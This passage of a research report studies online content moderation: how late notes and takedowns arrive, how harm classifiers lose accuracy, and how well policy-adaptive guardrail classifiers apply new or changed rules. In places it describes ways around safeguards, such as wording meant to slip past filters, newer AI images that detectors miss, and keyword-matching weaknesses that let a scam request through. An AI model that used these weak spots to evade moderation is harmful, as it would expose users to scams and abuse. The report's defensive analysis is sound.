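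The notes usually came too late to reduce reposts much. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts with notes received, on average, half of their first 36 hours of reposts within 6.25 hours. The notes reduced total reposts by only 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes shown two hours after posting would have reduced them by 52.3%.

The simple formula comes close to that estimate. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, about 80% of reposts are still to come after two hours, and preventing 61.2% of those would reduce the total by 49%. But 6.25 hours is about 15 times the half-life given for Twitter in the table. Users probably write notes mainly on posts that are still spreading, and those posts last longer than the average tweet. A platform shouldn't base its deadlines on the half-life of a typical post if the harmful posts that matter most last longer.

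*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) analysed more than two million Facebook posts from US news sources around the January 2021 Capitol riot. Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In an ordinary period before the riot, removing posts prevented 21% of the engagement they would otherwise have had. Nearly a week after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1% of their engagement. Those removals may have had other purposes, but they came far too late to limit what people saw.

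A platform can also slow a topic down while it decides what to do. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) simulated 454 bursts of misinformation on Twitter during the 2020 US election. Removing everything on a topic after 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%, and removing it after four hours cut them by 55.6%. Making the topic only 10% less viral after four hours still cut them by 45.3%.

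Slowing a topic is attractive for a new harm because the company can act before it finishes defining the harm. But this will also slow some true and important stories. Somebody also has to notice the topic first, and in simulations the benefit fell sharply when the platform acted on only a fifth of the bursts.

### How long illegal content stays up

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured delays using the posting and removal dates that platforms report to a database under the EU's Digital Services Act. For content that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, the estimated average delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

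Copyright accounted for 92% of YouTube's records, so its figure is less alarming than it looks. Its average delay for hate speech was 12 days. TikTok took about one day to remove content that endangered children and 54 days to remove fraud, so the delay varied greatly with the type of harm even within one company.

In their own reports for the same year, most of the platforms gave a median reaction time of under 24 hours after a notification. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or flags the content. The inference is reasonable, though the reports and the database do not cover exactly the same items. The audit also left out the more than 99% of removals that platforms classify as breaches of their own terms. The database has no record of illegal content that nobody ever found, so the true delays are probably longer.

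Truong and colleagues then simulated the effect of these delays on a network of about 10,000 Twitter users. When removal took nine hours or less on average, illegal content and people's exposure to it fell by about 95% or more. When it took one day on average, users saw illegal content about 60% less often. Beyond 46 days, removal made no real difference to the amount in circulation. The one-day result is better than the simple formula gives for Twitter, partly because moderators remove many posts within a few hours even when the average is one day.

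The audit also bears on legal deadlines. Germany used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. The Digital Services Act requires platforms only to act "expeditiously", though Schneider and Rizoiu took it to set the same 24-hour limit. A fixed deadline might not help much, because it runs from notification and most of the delay seems to come earlier. It could also push companies to remove lawful posts in a hurry.

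### X's review times in Britain

In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that it would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. The targets apply to the delay after users report a post through X's dedicated UK tool, and X has to meet them over three-month periods (Ofcom, 2026).

X has since submitted its first quarterly report, and Ofcom (2026) published an update on it on October 14. X met the targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), so its average review time was at most 24 hours. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the data appeared to show some improvement since the start of the year and that Ofcom will check them with its own tests.

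The targets allow some slow reviews. If X reviewed 85 of every 100 reports in six hours and the other 15 in five days, the average would be about 23 hours and X would meet both targets. Even a 24-hour review is late for a fast-moving post. With the half-life of 6.25 hours that Chuai and colleagues found, a post reported the moment it appeared would already have received about 93% of its reposts by then.

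Ofcom also doubted how effectively X removes illegal hate and terrorist content after the review. Punto Informatico interprets this to mean that the same material seems to be reappearing on the site. If so, X is struggling to match known content, which is the easier kind of detection. Facebook had largely got such matching working within a day of the Christchurch attack.

### Intervals in the platform cases

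Each interval in the table starts at the first documented harm. "None" means that an existing rule already applied. The cases are well known, so they are a poor guide to the average new harm, which may get less attention and have a longer delay. The unknown entries in the last two columns are the most serious gap, because a company can't show that a rule worked without knowing how much of the harm it found or whether people saw less of it.

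| Case | First documented harm | Time to a specific rule | Time to reliable detection | Time to a measured fall in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer posts wrongly removed from Instagram | October 2020 | None | About 9 months to a better detector; reliability unknown | About 2 years 4 months to a partial measure of fewer errors |
| Choking videos on YouTube | 2009 or earlier | About 10 years | Unknown | Unknown |
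| Tide Pod videos on YouTube | Early 2018 | About 1 year, though a general ban applied | Unknown | Unknown |
| Covert influence networks on Facebook | June 2015 | About 3 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | About 2 months on Reddit; none on Twitter | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI video of invented speech on Facebook | December 2017, for deepfakes of any kind | About 2 years | More than 7 years; not achieved by 2025 | Unknown |
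| Copies of the Christchurch video on Facebook | March 15, 2019 | None | Less than 1 day for most copies found | Unknown |
| New livestreamed shootings on Facebook | Before March 2019 | None | Unknown; faster detector within 15 weeks of Christchurch | Unknown |

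## How often does a harm classifier need retraining?

A classifier can get worse without anyone changing it. It learns from labelled examples, which come from a particular period, version of the rules and group of users. If any of these changes, the examples become a poorer guide to new posts. Measured drops in performance range from less than one point in a dataset covering eight years to more than 20 points within six months, so no single retraining interval suits every classifier.

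### Changes in content, rules and users

In early 2020, readers of a large German newspaper began arguing about lockdowns, masks and virologists. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that the word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in a sample of the newspaper's comments from March and April, up from 123 in the previous two months. A classifier trained on comments from 2019 had no examples of abuse about the pandemic. Old words can also acquire new meanings. In Britain, for example, people began using "gammon", a word for ham, as a political insult. People also change their wording on purpose to get past filters.

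A change of rule can make a classifier wrong even if users keep posting the same things. YouTube, for example, lowered its bar for banning a challenge from a risk of death to a risk of physical injury. A video of a stunt that could break someone's arm may have been allowed under the old rule and banned under the new one. To teach a classifier the difference, someone has to relabel the old examples as well as add new ones, or the training set will contain conflicting labels. *xList-Hate* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance can suffer without relabelling. It trained hate-speech models on one public dataset at a time, and several did noticeably worse on datasets whose creators had labelled hate speech by other criteria.

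The mix of users can change too. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts in English and 60% in Portuguese. If Portuguese accounts for 10% of the harmful posts, overall recall is 87%. If the platform grows in Brazil and that share rises to 40%, recall falls to 78%, even though the rule and the posts in each language haven't changed. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes a similar problem in an early handwriting-recognition contest, where the training samples came from US Census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'.

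### Why an old test set can hide the decline

Engineers usually test a classifier on a random part of their labelled data, so the training and test examples come from the same months and users and were labelled under the same rules. If the classifier scores 90% on that test in 2023, it will still score 90% on it in 2026, however badly it does on new posts. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a review of models that predict antisocial behaviour online, found that researchers train and test most of them on static datasets like this.

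Justen and colleagues measured how much a random split inflates a classifier's score. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on comments from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained the first only on comments from before the test period, as would happen in real use. The second's training data also included comments from the test months, as happens with a random split. Overall, the first scored 59.0 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the second scored 63.2. By June 2020 the gap had widened to almost ten points.

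Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets and found that older results were worse at predicting the next one. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled as the earlier result aged from one month to twelve. None of the 12 datasets was about harmful content, but Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, found something similar for hate speech. They ranked 20 models on four standard tests and again on each year of Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The correlations between the two rankings were slightly negative, but the uncertainty ranges all included zero, so the study gives no evidence that a model's rank on the standard tests predicts how well it handles changing language.

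### How much accuracy classifiers lose

Detectors of AI-made images show one of the clearest recent declines. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) collected 10,866 AI-generated images from posts that X users had annotated between 2023 and 2025, and matched them with the same number of real photographs. It tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on both sets without further training. The table shows the share of AI images that four of the six systems caught.

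| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (specialised detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The false-positive rates stayed roughly level. RINE's overall accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Image generators had probably improved and stopped leaving the traces the detectors had learned to recognise.

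The evidence on hate speech is harder to interpret. In the Reddit test by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, GPT-4o was the best of the 20 models, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 76 in 2017 to 60 in 2022. Most of that fall probably occurred because a smaller share of the 2022 posts were hateful. The scores of one small model, which labelled practically every post harmless, imply that the share fell from about half in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's precision enough to reduce its F1 to about 64.

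New vocabulary has some effect of its own. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o changed its classification of 9.4% of them.

In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) took a model trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 and tested it on tweets from each year since 2013. It scored 88 on tweets from 2022 and 58 on those from 2013, mostly because the early tweets were harder to classify. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, had a similar gap, from 91 to 60, and a model trained on examples from all ten years still scored only 64 on the 2013 tweets. The lack of training examples from the first three years explains perhaps 6 to 12 points of the drop in those years.

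Earlier studies found both large and very small losses in performance. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained models on five datasets. They split each dataset once at random and once by date, with the earliest 70% of posts for training and the latest 15% for testing. The table shows the F1 scores for models of the BERT family, a standard type of language model for classification.

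| Posts | Period covered | Random split | Split by date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |
| Chinese posts on Weibo, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |

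The 16.9-point loss is good evidence of real decline, because the later English tweets were not inherently harder. A general model that Jin and colleagues had not trained on the dataset scored seven points higher on them than on the random sample.

The Weibo result is an exception to the pattern in *HALTT* (2026), which reports that studies consistently find sharp drops in performance when hate-speech classifiers are tested on posts written long before or after their training data. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Weibo classifier held up because its dataset covered only sexism, a narrower range of topics than the other datasets. How the researchers collected the posts may also have mattered.

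A harm classifier's performance can drop quickly. Justen and colleagues cite work by Florio and others in which two classifiers lost 23 and 28 points on Italian tweets within six months. When Justen and colleagues divided German comments into four-month blocks and tested their own classifiers on later blocks, the classifiers lost up to 31 points. The largest losses came with the pandemic, which no one setting a fixed retraining schedule would have anticipated.

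### How Meta's Few-Shot Learner shortened the work

Retraining is slow mainly because people have to find and label examples. According to Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), this usually takes several months and requires thousands or even millions of examples for each new type of content. In December 2021 Meta announced the Few-Shot Learner, a system that needed far fewer examples.

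Meta trained the system in three stages. The first used billions of ordinary text examples to teach it general language. The second used posts that Meta's staff had labelled over the years, including both posts that broke a rule and borderline ones. The third used a short text explaining the new policy. By then the system had already learned a good deal about threats, insults and misleading claims, so Meta did not have to train it from scratch for a new rule.

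Engineers could use the system in three modes, depending on how many examples they had:

- In zero-shot mode, they gave it a description of the policy and no examples.
- In few-shot mode, they added fewer than 50 examples for it to consult.
- In the fine-tuned mode, they trained it further on a small number of labelled examples.

The Few-Shot Learner also handled labels differently from an ordinary classifier, which has a separate output for each harm category that has no meaning until the model has seen many labelled examples. Meta turned the label into a sentence, such as "This is hate speech", and attached it to the post. The model then judged whether the post entailed the sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true given what the post says. Engadget's *Meta's prototype moderation AI only needs a few examples of bad behavior* illustrates entailment with the statement that the president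 was assassinated, which entails that the president is dead.

In Meta's example, a post professes love for an ethnic group, then adds that this was a joke and that they should all be dead. The model should find that the post entails "This is hate speech". To add a new category, engineers could write a new sentence, perhaps "This post discourages vaccination", and the model could draw on what it already knew about those words. (Later classifiers that take the whole written policy as an input carry this idea further.)

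Meta tested the system on posts that used misleading or sensational claims to discourage COVID-19 vaccination. One such post asked "Vaccine or DNA changer?", which contains no explicit false statement and resembles few older posts. In another test, the system helped an existing classifier catch veiled threats, such as a post asking whether a man needed all his teeth. Meta reported that such content made up a smaller share of views after it introduced the system.

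Wired's *Facebook Says Its New AI Can Identify More Problems Faster* (2021) reported that automating a new rule took about six weeks, down from around six months. ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys ‘Few-Shot’ AI* repeated those figures but noted that Meta had not released specifics about the system's performance. Meta did not say in its announcement how far views of anti-vaccination posts fell, what share of them the system caught or how many innocent posts it flagged. It did state that the system beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average, but those were research methods, so the comparison does not show whether a classifier built in six weeks was as good as one that had taken six months.

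Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* also attributes a reduction in hate speech to the Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed, so the system's own contribution is unknown. Even if the six-week figure is right, six weeks is too long to respond to a craze that spreads within days.

### Retraining on a calendar

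The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) retrained a classifier every 13 weeks to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would attract the most engagement. Without retraining, the classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Engagement is not a harm, but the study shows how much a classifier's performance can drop within a year without retraining.

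*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's expected future performance. Suppose retraining costs $50,000, each missed post costs the equivalent of $1, and the number of posts the classifier misses per day rises by ten each day after training. After *T* days, it will have missed about 5*T*² extra posts. The average daily cost is 50,000/*T* + 5*T*, which is lowest when *T* is 100 days. If daily misses rose four times as fast, the best interval would be 50 days. In practice, it is hard to agree on a dollar value for a missed post, and one missed threat can matter far more than a thousand missed insults.

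### Retraining on a trigger

The alternative to retraining on a fixed schedule is to retrain when the classifier seems to have got worse. Fixed schedules usually did better in the largest direct comparison, although waiting for a trigger should waste less effort. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations, each with a limited number of retrainings. One trigger responded when the error rate passed a set level, and another when a statistical test detected a change in errors. On artificial data with a sudden change, models retrained on a fixed schedule were right 70% of the time afterwards, compared with about 62% and 61% for the two triggers. The triggers did slightly better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that advantage was not statistically significant.

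The error-rate trigger often reacted to random noise and used two-thirds or more of its retrainings before the real change came. The statistical test was too cautious and often missed gradual change, but on payment fraud data, where positive cases were rare, it used up its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial set-ups. New harms are usually rare too, so automatic triggers may also work poorly in moderation.

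Dasari's results may not transfer directly to moderation. The simulations used a simple linear model on artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults, and the model received the correct label immediately after each prediction. Moderators often get the correct label days later or never, which would make error-based triggers even worse. When the model updated after every example, the choice of retraining schedule made no practical difference, but a platform can update this way only with a steady supply of correct labels.

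A retraining trigger also has to measure the right kind of change. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several alarms on a dataset of online comments. The alarm for overall change in the text did not go off, reading 0.08 against a threshold of 0.30. Other alarms did go off, one because the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by about three percentage points, and another because the classifier was missing more toxic comments.

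Xin and colleagues then updated the classifier with 800 selected examples, and recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. On a second dataset, of hate speech written to fool classifiers, recall rose from 71% to 85%. However, they also used newer comments to reset the threshold, aiming for 85% recall, and F1 on the second dataset barely changed, so much of the gain there may have come from the new threshold rather than the retraining. Their finding that selected examples worked better than random ones is also doubtful. The figures reported for the first dataset imply that half the test comments were toxic for one method and only a third for the other, although both methods should have been tested on the same comments.

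### Which triggers suit a harm classifier?

A rule change is the most dependable trigger, because the company knows the date in advance and can relabel old examples before it arrives.

A rise in successful appeals shows that a classifier is removing more innocent posts, but appeals are a poor way to detect the harmful posts it misses, because those lead to an appeal only if someone has reported them first. The image detectors in *The Synthetic Media Shift* lost much of their recall while their false alarms stayed level, so appeals against removals would not have revealed the decline.

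Auditors can find both kinds of error by labeling a fresh sample of posts and comparing their labels with the classifier's. This is difficult, again, because harm is rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, they would need to read about two million random messages to find 200 harmful ones, and an estimate of 90% recall would still be uncertain by about four percentage points either way. They can reduce the work by sampling as Bokaei and colleagues did for their Persian dataset, drawing half the tweets at random and the other half in equal numbers from each tenth of a classifier's score range. They then have to weight the results, since the sample has a far larger share of high-scoring posts than ordinary traffic does.

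Retraining is not always the right response to an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds two options: alerting staff and returning to an earlier version of the model. If a faulty update caused the decline in performance, restoring the earlier version is quicker than collecting new examples for retraining.

For most harm classifiers, it is sensible to retrain on a regular schedule and also whenever the rule changes or an audit finds a clear loss. Dasari suggests testing a similar combination but did not simulate one. The schedule also has to leave enough time to train and launch each model. In Dasari's simulations, when this took slightly longer than the interval between retrainings, the system skipped every other one.

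### What AI developers disclose

Customers who rely on a developer's classifier would want to know how recent its training examples are. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found training cut-off dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but not for two other models they tested, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective API. Other companies can use both services to filter text. Perspective API, from Google's parent company Alphabet, scores comments for toxicity. Customers could use a cut-off date to work out which events and slang were too recent to be in a classifier's training data, but not how often the developer retrains it.

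In a system like Anthropic's, some classifiers are general Claude models given instructions, so even a published retraining interval would cover only part of the system. The developer can revise the instructions at any time, but the model's knowledge of language still dates from its last training. Customers can check whether a classifier is getting less accurate by testing it on a small set of recent, labelled messages from their own users and replacing the oldest messages each month.

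## Can a guardrail apply a new rule without being retrained?

A policy-adaptive classifier receives the written policy along with the content it judges. When a company edits the policy, the next verdict should follow the new text, without a new training set or a new model. In tests from 2025 and 2026, these classifiers applied short, self-contained rules fairly well, but did much worse when a rule had exceptions or banned something that had previously counted as harmless.

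### Policy and content in, reasoning and verdict out

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone can download and modify. A company gives the model a policy and a message, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Only the policy text defines the harm category, so a gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of labelled posts.

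OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a model policies to apply and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. This taught the model to reach a judgment from a policy, so it could also apply policies it had not seen.

When OpenAI launches a product, it often starts with a strict policy and has Safety Reasoner apply it carefully, then adjusts the policy as it learns the real risks. OpenAI says updating a policy this way is faster than retraining a classifier, but gives no figure. Safety Reasoner also checks output from OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, step by step, and can block an unsafe result while the system is still making it.

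The written reasoning lets staff see which part of the policy a verdict relied on, but they can't fully trust it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

### Writing a rule about a phone scam

Suppose a company that runs a chatbot learns that criminals are phoning people and posing as their relatives to ask for money. It writes this rule: "Flag requests for help in pretending to be someone's relative to get money." A user then asks for a phone script in which a grandson says he is in jail and needs bail tonight. The request clearly violates the rule because it contains everything the rule describes.

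Another user asks for a realistic script of such a call, claiming to need it for a workshop that teaches pensioners to recognise one. This user does want help with a pretence, but apparently not to get money. The message doesn't show whether the workshop exists, and a criminal could type the same words. Careful reviewers would disagree about this request, and either verdict from a model would be defensible.

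The company has to decide which requests to allow, then write a rule that the classifier can apply using only the message. It might write: "Flag any request for a script that a caller could use to pose as a relative and ask for money, whatever reason the user gives. Do not flag requests to explain how these calls work or to list their warning signs." The workshop request is now a violation, though the chatbot can still offer the organiser a list of warning signs. The company could instead have allowed scripts for training, if it was willing to help some criminals who claimed to be trainers. The new wording settles the case because the classifier only has to identify the kind of text requested, which it can do without knowing the user's purpose.

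The reworded rule also catches a novelist who wants a scam call for a book. The company could add an exception for fiction, but it would then need a condition to stop criminals from claiming to be novelists. Each edit takes minutes, but the company should then rerun the classifier on a set of messages it has already labeled, because an edit that fixes one case can break others.

### How often the verdicts are right

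OpenAI measured its models' multi-policy accuracy by giving each model several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. Safety Reasoner did best with 52.2%, followed by the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model with 46.3%, the smaller one with 43.6%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode with 43.2%. The general models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard scored only about 32%, so the extra training helped considerably.

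A model that scores 46% can be much more accurate than that on each individual policy. A model that applied ten policies and got each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. With five policies, it would need about 86% accuracy on each to do about as well. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so the scores are more useful for comparing the models than for judging how reliable any of them is.

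OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. It therefore makes sense for a company facing a new harm to start with a policy-adaptive classifier and collect labelled examples while it runs. The company should include some randomly chosen messages, because a classifier trained only on messages that the first one flagged would probably miss the same things.

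In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They used AI models to generate 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and to write three policies for each conversation. The simplest policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary, so that a model could not rely on what it had already learned about fraud or hate speech. The classifier had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually about six. The table shows how often it got the whole list right.

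| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The rise from 2.0% to 42.3% is the most useful result for anyone writing a policy. In the one-rule-at-a-time test, the researchers showed the model each rule together with the parts of the policy that affected it. The model could apply exceptions reasonably well this way, but it could not work out by itself how all 29 rules fitted together. A company can therefore improve results considerably by splitting up a long policy, if it is willing to run the model once per rule for each conversation.

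Zhang and colleagues also looked at why models failed. With separate rules, a common mistake was matching keywords, such as treating a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed. With exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to fit the exception and missed the context that ruled it out. In the scam example, a model might allow a criminal's request because it contained the word "novel".

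This test is stricter than most guardrails need. A filter that flags a conversation for breaking five rules when it broke six still flags the right conversation. The full list of broken rules matters more when the penalty depends on the rule, or when a user appeals and wants to know what they did wrong.

### Reading the rule or recognising the harm

A classifier can correctly flag a death threat without using the policy, because almost any policy prohibits death threats. Researchers therefore test whether a model follows the policy's text by changing the rule and keeping the content the same.

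Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard, a classifier built to accept custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, switched in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's accuracy on another test also fell from about 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules.

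Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training made DynaGuard worse at following a policy. That is plausible, but they compared DynaGuard with a smaller general model rather than the model it was made from, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with images. It paired each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of rules, and nearly every image was allowed under some sets and banned under others. An image with nudity might be allowed under a medical policy and banned under a family one, much like the breast cancer posts on Instagram. The paper scored models on whether their verdicts changed when the rules did. Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier with a fixed taxonomy, scored 1.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6.

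Song and colleagues' own model, trained on pairs of policies that required opposite verdicts on the same image, scored 72.1. This training seems to be a good way to make a model apply the rule it is given, but the benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar policies. On policy definitions held back from training, the model's plain accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini and 90% for people.

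In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) used a related approach at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They edited rules, for example by adding an exemption or widening a ban, and relabeled the same content to match. In its slow mode, their model, also called SingGuard, checks the content against each current rule in turn. They compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, on 2,000 examples divided equally among the four situations in the table.

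| Correct verdict before and after the rules changed | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy, slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, still unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe, still safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe, now safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe, now unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The "safe, now unsafe" row is the closest to a new harm, because the company has just banned something its old rules allowed. SingGuard enforced the new ban in 57% of cases, compared with 38% for the general model. That is a large improvement, but a filter that misses 43% of violations can't be the only protection against a serious harm. SingGuard's training didn't help when a rule change made content acceptable, and it did slightly worse than the general model in those cases.

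### The cost of reasoning about every message

SingGuard takes 7.28 seconds per item in its slow mode, which reasons before giving a verdict, and 0.43 seconds when it gives a verdict directly. A hybrid mode starts with a quick verdict and reasons further only if the model's confidence is below a threshold. It takes 0.67 seconds on average, and its accuracy when rules change is 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for the slow mode.

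For a chatbot that receives a million messages a day, the slow mode would keep about 84 machines busy around the clock and the hybrid mode about eight, if each machine handled one message at a time. Having a small classifier select which messages the slower model reviews, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm, can cut the work further. If the classifier sent 2% of messages to the slow model, two machines would be enough to run it, even if it reasoned about every message it received.

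Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI also sometimes shows the user a reply while the check is still running, and intervenes if the check finds a problem. This avoids a wait, but the user may have read something harmful by then.

The two-stage arrangement can miss new harms because the small classifier is a conventional one, which passes on only the kinds of messages it was trained to select. A new rule about biology can take effect immediately because messages about biology already reach the slower model, but a new rule about callers who pose as relatives may have no effect because the classifier doesn't pass those messages on. The company would have to train another small classifier or, until it had one, pay for the slower model to read far more of the traffic.

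Misses at the two stages also add up. If the small classifier forwards 95% of harmful messages to the slower model, and the slower model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the written policy can reduce only the slower model's misses.

### Making training data from the policy

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues introduced Roblox Guard 1.0, a classifier from the gaming platform Roblox, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (December 2025). They trained it on about 384,000 examples from several sources and kept each source's own harm categories, so that it would learn to work with many taxonomies. The classifier takes about 0.87 seconds to check a message.

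Most of the model's success with Roblox's rules came from having trained on them. On Roblox's own test of 2,872 exchanges, the model had an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers present this as evidence that it can handle a specialised taxonomy without extra tuning. But nearly half of the training examples came from AI models, and the researchers had given one of these models Roblox's policy and asked it to invent attempts to get around it. When they trained a version without those examples, its score on the Roblox test fell to 20.3%.

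The datasets that Roblox Guard had not trained on are a better test of adaptation, and its results on them were mixed. It scored 79.1% on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real chatbot users, beating all six rival models. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it scored 70.3%, well below Llama Guard 3's 79.4%.

The Roblox work is more valuable as a way to retrain faster. A company with a new rule could have AI models write and label thousands of examples instead of waiting for users to supply real ones. The models might not generate every kind of violation, so the company would still need to test the classifier on real messages.

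### Changing the precedents

CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, keeps the policy in a library of past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a structured summary of a new post and keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word.
2. Another model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar the post is to earlier ones.
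3. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in the library. Each one votes for its own label, but only if the new post is similar enough to it.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If none of the old posts is similar enough to vote, the new post goes to a human reviewer.

Staff can change the policy by relabeling precedents, adding new ones, or adjusting how similar a post must be to a precedent for that precedent to count toward the decision. They don't need to retrain the models or rewrite a prompt.

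Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts in one area of policy, hostility between men and women. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk, and a policy change then altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. CaseLaw's recall, averaged over the four levels, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a conventionally fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. A general model given only the policy and no examples fell from about 50% to 46%.

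These results are impressive, but CaseLaw relied on experts to relabel its precedents. If the policy change affected its library at the same rate as the whole set, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 posts needed new labels. The fairest comparison would be with a conventional classifier retrained on the same 8,000 labels. CaseLaw avoids retraining but still requires relabelling, which is often the slower part. It makes most sense for a narrow change, where staff may have to relabel only 50 precedents and could finish in an afternoon.

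A completely new harm has no precedents. Posts unlike anything in the library would go to reviewers, whose decisions could become the first precedents. This is an advantage over a classifier that always gives an answer. But posts containing some new harms look like old, harmless posts. A video of a dangerous new stunt could resemble hundreds of videos of safe stunts, and those precedents would favor leaving it up.

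### A test on Bluesky's policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand. Of the 1,000 chosen at random, 2.7% were harmful. They then gave Bluesky's policy to two specialised safety models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, and to the general models these were made from. Llama Guard 4 has its own fixed taxonomy, while Shieldstral is designed to accept different policies. The table shows the results for the random posts.

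| Model, with Bluesky's policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 4, its general counterpart | 6.7% | 30% | 83% |
| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 7% | 96% |
| Mistral, its general counterpart | 9.7% | 22% | 88% |

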